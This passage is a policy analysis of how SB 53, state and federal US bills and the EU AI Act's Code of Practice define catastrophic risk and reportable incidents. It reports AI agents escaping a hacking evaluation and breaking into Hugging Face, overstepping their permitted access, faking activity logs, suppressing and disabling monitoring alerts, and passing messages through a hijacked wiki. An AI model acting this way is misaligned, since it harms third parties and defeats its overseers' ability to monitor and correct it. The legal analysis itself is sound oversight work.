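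A shared definition is useful because a developer can run one set of tests and write one framework, and officials in different states can compare the reports they receive. It also lets a state pass a law without first hiring its own bioweapons experts. Lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20 percent of the country's population but about 40 percent of its AI market (Capitol News Illinois, 2026), so a common rule there reaches most companies that matter. Other states may join them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it.

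But the states that copy California's definition also copy its omissions. Several of these, such as cyberattacks directed by people, date from September 2025, when California legislators amended the bill to meet opponents' concerns. New York and Illinois added duties but did not change the list of harms. The small-company argument is also weaker than it sounds, because most of the duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Many of those companies already test whether their models help human hackers, so adding human-directed cyberattacks to the definition would probably cost them little.

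Some observers are suspicious of the strategy. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* remarks that a well-resourced laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list. The rules can still be useful, because a legal duty stops a company from quietly abandoning a practice. But the overlap suggests that a standard the leading companies find comfortable is unlikely to cover dangers they have not already chosen to address.

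### The federal drafts

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) finds that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk largely matches the states' but omits the words "single incident". That omission would make it much easier to cover an agent that stole $2 million from each of 600 companies. The draft also counts some events in which nobody is hurt as critical safety incidents, but it leaves out models that deceive their developers.

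The two sponsors introduced a revised version in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) keeps the states' exclusions and restores the item on deception. It also treats any theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, which fixes one of the worst gaps in the state laws. PolicyRisk's summary, *FRONTIER Act*, gives the familiar thresholds of more than 50 people or $1 billion.

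The definition would have more force under this bill than in any of the states. In California, it determines what a company discloses. Under this bill, the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders restricting a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

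Other federal proposals depart from the California wording. An amendment the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June covers AI that substantially facilitates an "offensive cyber weapon", including in attacks that people direct. It also covers disruption of critical infrastructure, even without an attack or a crime. The dosing error would come closer to qualifying under this amendment than under any of the state laws, although an accident in one town might not have a significant enough effect on national public health. OpenAI's federal blueprint relies on the term "severe risk" for its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability but never defines it, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

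In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add AI containment language to the FRONTIER Act after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, lists fewer kinds of risk than the state laws do. According to Politico's description, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above California's thresholds, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Politico wrote that the language mirrors SB 53. The harm thresholds match, but as described, the draft leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons,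 crimes other than cyberattacks, and models that evade only their user's control, so the government could not block a model for helping an amateur make nerve gas. The cyberattack item may be broader than California's, since the description does not mention human oversight.

Federal law could also stop states from correcting the definition. The June draft would have barred state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years, whatever harm they addressed. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft would turn the states' "floor" into a "federal ceiling" and block action on emerging harms. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal proposal so far on frontier AI safety but a net loss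 as written because of the preemption clause. The FRONTIER Act would bar new state obligations on catastrophic risk, so states would probably keep more freedom to regulate harms outside the definition.

The Anthropic draft would also override the three state laws. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has since said the company will revise the wording on state laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and criticizes Cimino's statement that the draft does not contain everything Anthropic wants to see in law.

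## The European Union's systemic-risk list

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk, and recital 110, an explanatory passage that precedes the articles, gives examples. Unlike the laws in California, New York and Illinois, the Act has no closed list of dangers. The Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out a procedure for deciding which risks a company must assess, and requires every signatory to assess four in particular. The independent experts who wrote the Code produced three drafts before the final text. The sharpest dispute about the list was whether to include threats to fundamental rights among the compulsory risks.

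### The definition and its examples

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must:

- be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models
- have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole
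- be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the developer through the companies that build products on its model to their customers

The EU definition can cover harm that builds up over thousands of small decisions because, unlike SB 53's, it does not require a single incident. It also gives fundamental rights the same standing as public health and public security.

Read literally, however, the market condition means that damage to rights counts only if it has a significant impact on the EU market. A model that helped one ministry identify protesters might violate many people's rights without meeting that condition. A court would probably interpret the condition broadly, because the Act's stated purposes include a high level of protection for fundamental rights.

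The European Commission's *Recital 110* page reproduces the recital, which lists two groups of examples. The first is a set of harms: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to public health, negative effects on democratic processes and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The second covers risks that "international approaches have so far identified", and most of it closely follows the G7's Hiroshima code. This second group includes CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, control problems and self-replicating models, but also bias, discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy.

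A recital helps a court interpret an article but creates no duty of its own, so a company does not break the law simply by ignoring one of these examples.

### How a company identifies its risks

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, turn the definition into a procedure. Under Measure 2.1, a signatory must always treat the four risks in Appendix 1.4 as systemic, whatever it thinks of its own model. It must also search for other systemic risks, in three steps:

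1. It compiles a list of risks that could come from the model and might be systemic, based on the five types of harm in Appendix 1.1, which repeat the Act's categories. It has to draw on a set of examples that includes major accidents, non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment, democratic processes and concentration of power. It must also consider incidents involving similar models and relevant information from the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.
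2. It analyzes the nature and sources of each risk. Appendix 1.2 repeats the Act's conditions as "essential characteristics" and adds six contributing ones, such as harm that happens quickly or is hard to reverse. Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources, from the ability to control physical systems to a tendency toward discriminatory bias.
3. It decides which of the risks are systemic.

For each risk it identifies, the company must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and keep monitoring after release. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors such as tests that underestimate the model's abilities. If the risks are not acceptable, it must add safeguards or keep the model off the market, and then assess the risks again.

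The four compulsory risks also have a stricter test for acceptability. For each one, the company must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. These tiers resemble the capability thresholds in company frameworks. For any other systemic risk, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

### The four compulsory risks

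| Risk | The Code's definition | Main difference from SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, including by making weapons or materials much easier to obtain or more damaging | Includes accidents, and the model's help need not be expert-level |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No minimum amount of harm |
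| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by automating the search for vulnerabilities | Includes attacks that people direct |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of behavior or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | No equivalent in SB 53 |

The cyber item covers the largest gap in the American definitions. It includes attacks that people direct at every stage, and it applies even if a model only lowers the barrier for attackers.

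Surprisingly, the CBRN item includes the word "accidents". The drafters may have been thinking of events such as the escape of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory, but a wrong dose of chlorine at the water plant is arguably a chemical accident too. The developer could reasonably reply that the item doesn't cover such an error, because signatories must resolve doubts about the appendix in light of Article 3(65)'s definition of systemic risk, which an error at one plant would hardly meet.

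The loss-of-control item covers several ways people could lose control of a model, including deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in its goals, and creating or improving other models by itself. Faster AI research therefore matters here mainly as a way of losing control, whereas Google DeepMind's first framework treated it as a separate domain.

Harmful manipulation is the risk on the list that has the least in common with American law. The definition requires "strategic" distortion, so a model that confidently repeats a false rumor would probably not qualify. A fraud against one pensioner would probably not qualify either, because the manipulation has to target large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Samwald and colleagues were especially concerned about long exchanges in which people do not know that a model is influencing them.

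The manipulation category required more of companies than the other three. Few company policies still covered persuasion, since OpenAI had dropped it three months before the Code appeared. Signatories had to define measurable risk tiers for it, which OpenAI had struggled to do in its first framework. Some developers have since added manipulation to their policies.

### An example: discrimination in hiring

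Suppose a software company builds a hiring tool on a frontier model and sells it to 4,000 employers across the EU. The model tends to give lower scores to applicants with foreign surnames. Discrimination is not one of the four compulsory risks, so the model's developer has to assess it only if the developer's search for other systemic risks identifies it.

The developer can't leave discrimination out of its search, because non-discrimination is one of the examples it has to draw on. Some of the analysis also points toward a systemic risk, because the same bias reaches thousands of employers through one product and could plausibly have a significant impact on the labor market.

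It is unclear whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models. The developer could point out that older and smaller models have similar biases. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* warns that large-scale discrimination may fall outside the Act's definition for this reason, even though it can destabilize institutions. A reasonable reply is that employers might never have let an older model read whole applications, interview candidates and reject them without review. If so, the scale of the harm depends on the new capabilities, even though the bias does not.

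The Code does not settle which argument is right, and the developer is the first to decide whether the risk is systemic. If it decides that the risk is not, its duty to assess that risk under the Code largely ends. A developer that does consider it systemic still chooses how many scenarios to write, which criteria to use and how much discrimination is acceptable. Developers have much of the same freedom in the later stages of assessing harmful manipulation, but they cannot avoid that assessment by deciding that manipulation is not systemic.

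The main check on this freedom is the report that the developer must give the AI Office by the time it releases a model. In the report, the developer must describe how it searched for risks of the five types and justify its conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable. The Office can then ask why the developer left out discrimination. Outsiders may find it harder to do so, since the Code requires the developer to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

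### From six risks to four

The drafters published the first draft of the Code of Practice on November 14, 2024. It listed six types of systemic risk: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) included a separate section for comments on the "Taxonomy of systemic risks".

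The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept discrimination on the compulsory list, but cautioned that unchanged passages were not necessarily final because the drafters might not have reached them yet. In March 2025, the drafters moved discrimination to a separate list of risks for companies to consider.

| Risk | November 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
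| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory, as a separate risk | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Compulsory, and includes mass misinformation | Compulsory, as harmful manipulation | Compulsory, as harmful manipulation |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | On a list for consideration | An example that companies must draw on in their search |

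Manipulation stayed on the list, but its definition became narrower. The November text had included large-scale misinformation and loss of trust in the media, both of which a model could cause without anyone trying to deceive the public. The July definition focuses on strategic attempts to change what people believe or do.

The July text also simplified the Code as a whole, reducing the 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to ten in the final Safety and Security chapter. But the drafters gave the wider search for risks more structure by starting it from the Act's five types of harm. This gave discrimination, privacy and democratic processes a definite place in the procedure again, but did not restore the guarantee that providers would assess them.

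### The dispute over fundamental rights

Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act, including Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, protested against the March draft. They wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, objecting that the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy was becoming voluntary. They considered it undemocratic to use a code of practice to narrow a law that the Parliament and the member states had agreed on. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, also criticized the draft for removing discrimination from the compulsory list.

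The critics had a strong textual argument, because Article 3(65) names fundamental rights and does not rank them below public security. The EU's older Digital Services Act is more explicit. As *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* explains, it makes fundamental rights one of four categories of systemic risk that the largest online platforms must address. The paper concludes that this law identifies systemic risks better than the AI Act does.

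In the final text, the drafters, Samwald and colleagues, say the four risks follow from the Act's types of harm, from the nature and sources of systemic risk, and from "international approaches", which recital 110 mentions. The last reason is weak because the recital's list of internationally recognized risks includes bias, disinformation and privacy, so it cannot explain why assessing the risk of CBRN weapons is compulsory and assessing the risk of discrimination is not.

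The requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced models better supports leaving bias off the list. A model's ability to help with weapons or hacking clearly grows as models improve, while bias has no such simple relationship with capability. But the same paper also questions whether large-scale manipulation is specific to advanced models, and the drafters kept that risk. A more capable model should plausibly be better at persuading people, which would justify treating manipulation differently from bias, but this is a judgment about the evidence rather than a requirement of the Act.

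Industry complained that the Code was too demanding. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Kaplan objected to the Code in general and did not single out the risk list. Still, his refusal shows the difficulty for the drafters, who needed companies to sign voluntarily. A longer compulsory list would have given reluctant companies another reason to refuse.

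For people worried about discrimination, the compromise is better than the March draft because a company must now follow a set procedure before it can set the risk aside. How much this helps depends heavily on whether the AI Office questions the results. If the Office accepts a standard paragraph explaining that bias is not specific to advanced models, the four compulsory risks will in practice be the whole list.

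### What counts as a serious incident

Commitment 9 of the Code requires signatories to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline for an initial report depends on the type of harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
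| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, even indirectly. The company must report even if it has not confirmed a causal link but thinks one is reasonably likely.

None of these categories depends on the four compulsory risks, so the reporting duty is in some ways much wider than the duty to assess risks in advance. If the hiring tool's bias breaches EU equality law, the developer must report it within 15 days, even if it had decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk. The same deadline applies if the dosing error at the water plant seriously injures sixty people, an accident that SB 53 does not require the developer to report.

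The Code of Practice also treats stolen model weights very differently than the American state laws do. A signatory has five days to report a serious theft, whether or not the theft has hurt anyone.

A wide definition is of limited use if nobody notices the harm. Rejected applicants rarely learn why a tool scored them badly, and a model's developer may know even less. To address this, the Code requires signatories to check sources such as police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases, and to tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report incidents.

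After the initial report, the company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report includes a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Misbehavior that does no measurable damage is a harder case. In 2026, researchers found that OpenAI agents had occupied a dormant German wiki for two months, written about 18,000 posts, and used the site to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nothing was stolen and that no reporting deadline clearly applied. OpenAI reported the incident to the Commission anyway, but the Commission would not say when it received the report.

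The takeover could count as a cybersecurity breach, which would make the five-day deadline relevant, but it is doubtful that the breach was "serious". The Code calls events that could have become serious incidents "near misses". Companies must consider them when assessing risks, but the Code sets no deadline for reporting them. The California rule on deceptive models is stricter in this respect because it can require a report before anyone is hurt.

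### Legal force and signatories

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 are mandatory. The article lets a provider rely on the Code to show compliance until the EU adopts formal technical standards. A provider that does not sign must show compliance by other adequate means. Meta refused to sign, so it does not have to follow the Code's procedure, but Article 55 still applies to it.

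A company that signs the Code can still be penalized. The Code says that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could accept that a company carried out the procedure and still find that the company missed a systemic risk. But the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

The Commission found the Code adequate on August 1, 2025, three weeks after its publication. Early signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not those on transparency and copyright. Signing that chapter still committed xAI to assessing all four compulsory risks, including manipulation.

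### Enforcement since August 2026

Besides imposing fines, the Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and restrict a model's availability. Its resources for this work are modest, as the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that, in announcing the new powers, the Commission said providers of the most advanced models have to address cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and "threats to fundamental rights". The last of these is not among the Code's four risks. This gives some support to the critics' reading of Article 3(65), though a press announcement does not settle what the Act requires.

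The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission was asking developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing the models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission separately questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) describes requests to dozens of companies after a series of incidents, but many of those requests were probably about copyright.

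None of the topics that Virkkunen described would directly reveal whether a company had wrongly left discrimination out of its assessment, but other questions might. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so an employee who thinks a company dismissed a risk too easily can report it.

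The first real dispute is over models that escape during testing. In July, OpenAI agents escaped an evaluation and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by October the Commission was investigating both companies. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

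These incidents come close to the Code's descriptions of loss of control and cyber offence, but Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in therefore probably falls outside the reporting duty, since the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. On this view, the duty does not cover the stage at which companies run their most demanding tests.

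Digital SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues the opposite. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a released product available in Europe, so OpenAI has a duty to secure it and report serious incidents. If Sol was already on the market at the time of the break-in, this is a good argument that the duty applied to Sol, but it does not cover the unreleased model that OpenAI considers chiefly responsible.

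The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, not escapes. The Code provides a stronger basis for requiring a report, because signatories promised to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. OpenAI signed the Code, so it may have committed to reporting more than the Act can compel. However, the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, and a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities that Article 2(8) exempts.

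## Two early tests of the California law

SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, which tested the duty to report incidents and led to a lawsuit by the state.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for extra safeguards on such models, in case a model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, the watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*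 (Nolan, 2026).

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that the model lacked such autonomy, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure this.

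The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an older and weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Attorney General's Office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The lawsuit the office filed against OpenAI in November centers on the July attack.

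The company, not the legislature, wrote the words in dispute. SB 53 has no "high" category and requires no particular safeguard, but it makes a large developer's own promises enforceable. A company's categories can also be wider than the statute's. OpenAI's "high" category is for models that could facilitate serious cyber harm, even with a person in charge, while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if a model conducts it without meaningful human oversight. A developer might argue that the state can't enforce the wider part of such a promise. That argument would be fairly weak here, because the missing safeguards were meant for models that deceive or evade their developer, a danger SB 53 covers.

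OpenAI's claim of ambiguity would help it more against a charge of making misleading statements about compliance than against a charge of failing to comply. The ban on misleading statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith, so OpenAI might escape a penalty for saying it had complied even if it was wrong. The duty to comply has no such exemption. A court would have to decide what the framework promised, and could then treat an honest misreading as a less severe violation with a smaller penalty.

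OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the passage before the release. SB 53 lets a company change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days and gives a reason. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law only requires a company to choose its own safety plan, follow it and tell the truth about it. Holding companies to their own plans also gives them a reason to make vague promises, since it is much easier to show that a company skipped a specific safeguard than that its precautions were not "appropriate".

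### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, but had not told them to attack anyone outside the test. Agents running on the models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to get information that would help them with the test.

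About 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR figures reported by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped it without OpenAI's help and found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

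At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Reporters also concluded that the attack was not reportable, and they were almost certainly right for three of the four kinds of critical safety incident.

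The item on model weights covers theft, alteration and unauthorized access only if they result in death or injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so this item would not have applied even if the agents had copied OpenAI's most advanced model onto the internet.

The item on loss of control also requires death or bodily injury, so OpenAI's loss of control over hundreds of agents was not enough to require a report. If the agents had instead broken into a hospital and a patient had died as a result, OpenAI would have had to report the attack.

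The third possibility is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The attack closely fits part of the definition of catastrophic risk, because the agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But there were no casualties, and nobody has reported property damage close to $1 billion. The state could still have argued that agents able to do this might have caused a disaster elsewhere, and that the smaller harm at Hugging Face came from the same risk. Snow's reference to a threshold suggests that the office reads this item more narrowly and looks at the harm that actually happened.

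### Deception during an evaluation

The fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer, is harder to rule out because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. The law's exception for evaluations applies only to this kind of incident, so an injury caused by a loss of control during a test is still reportable. KQED described the exception too broadly when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, as did Mission Local when it described the reporting duty as covering incidents outside an evaluation.

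Even for deception, the California Legislature excluded only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the use of deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. The exception clearly covers a test in which researchers give a model a reason to lie to them and watch whether it does. OpenAI's test was for hacking, and a model can hack a practice target without deceiving the people who run the test, so the exception probably does not apply. OpenAI could reply that hackers routinely disguise what they are doing, so a realistic hacking test elicits deception too. That argument is reasonable for deception aimed at the target, but less so for deception aimed at OpenAI.

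The state would still have to prove the rest of the item, starting with deception. Mission Local reported that METR found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This could count as deception if the agents meant to hide their conduct from OpenAI's monitoring, but probably not if they only wanted an automated grader to accept their answers. The messages the agents left for one another are weaker evidence, because communicating where nobody is looking is not necessarily deceptive.

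The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the law does not specify the baseline for that increase. If the baseline is the risk OpenAI had estimated before the test, agents that conceal their conduct and then attack a real company are good evidence of an increase. If the state has to show that a disaster causing more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage had become more likely, OpenAI can more easily dispute this, since the agents were pursuing a test score and did fairly limited damage.

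Snow's testimony does not settle the question, because he may not have known about the faked logs. He spoke before METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published their findings in late August. The reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI might have discovered the deception well after it learned of the attack.

A later disclosure may fit the item better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The evaluation exception would not protect OpenAI if this happened during ordinary work. The state would still need to show that the agents used deception rather than simply turning the monitoring off. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders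 cannot easily tell whether OpenAI filed one.

### What else in SB 53 could apply

OpenAI's regular summaries to the state on catastrophic risk from internal use might have had to cover the attack. The act does not define "internal use", but running hundreds of agents on a company's own computers is a use in the ordinary sense. One could argue that the term covers only employees using a model for their work, not testing it, but the dangers of both are much the same. The larger weakness is that the company has to summarize only its assessments, so it could report that it considers the risk of a catastrophic escape low without describing the attack on Hugging Face.

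OpenAI's duty to follow its own framework could matter more. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight. The framework must also describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents and protects unreleased model weights. If OpenAI promised to monitor its tests continuously and failed to, the Attorney General could seek a penalty even though the attack was not reportable. The state would need to find a specific promise, and OpenAI could again argue about the wording.

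SB 53 also bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. In his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The alleged conduct closely resembles what SB 53 prohibits, but to use the ban, Bonta would have to show that the statements concerned catastrophic risk and not just ordinary cybersecurity.

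None of this would necessarily have alerted the state to the attack in time to act. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Most of what the public knows about the attack comes from disclosures by Hugging Face and OpenAI and from outside investigators whom OpenAI let in. OpenAI limited their work to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the incident.

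### The same attack under other laws

New York's amended RAISE Act would have made little difference had it been in force, because it copies California's four kinds of incident. Earlier American bills and the EU Code of Practice are stricter.

| Law | Would the developer have to report the attack? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only if the faked logs count as deception that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days |
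| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Probably, if the attack showed an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| SB 1047 | Probably, if the attack demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach, unless the AI Act's exemption for research and testing applies | 5 days |

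Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right, because developers would have had to report a model that did something no user had requested, even if no one was injured. The incident would also have had to increase risk, which leaves some doubt, but that condition is easier to meet than SB 53's requirement of deception. SB 1047 would also have required outside audits from 2026, and these might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's testing before July.

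A serious breach is enough under the European rules, even without proof of deception or a threat of catastrophe, so most of the argument about what the agents intended doesn't arise. It is uncertain whether the rules apply before release, because the AI Act exempts testing before a model is on the market. California's definition has no general exemption for unreleased models, so SB 53 is broader in this one respect.

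### California's lawsuit

Fifteen attorneys general from other states, including Pennsylvania, Texas and Florida, relied on more general laws and wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show it could run them safely. SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a test, and none of the 15 states has a similar law.

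California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 30. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the state was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry was complying with California law. Bonta already had some influence over OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report, says OpenAI signed a binding agreement when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025. The agreement included security commitments, such as an internal committee to review the safety of each model.

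On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The first page of the complaint cites two laws:

- the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices
- California's law on public nuisances, which lets the state act against interference with rights that a community shares

Neither law requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Both also allow the state to seek remedies beyond the civil penalties available under SB 53. In this lawsuit, Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

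SB 53 could still be relevant, because a business practice that breaks another law can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those policies include its published framework, the same facts might support a claim under SB 53.

The penalties may be small. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. Another method, such as counting the people OpenAI misled, might produce a far larger figure. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order restricting its tests would probably matter more than the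 penalties.

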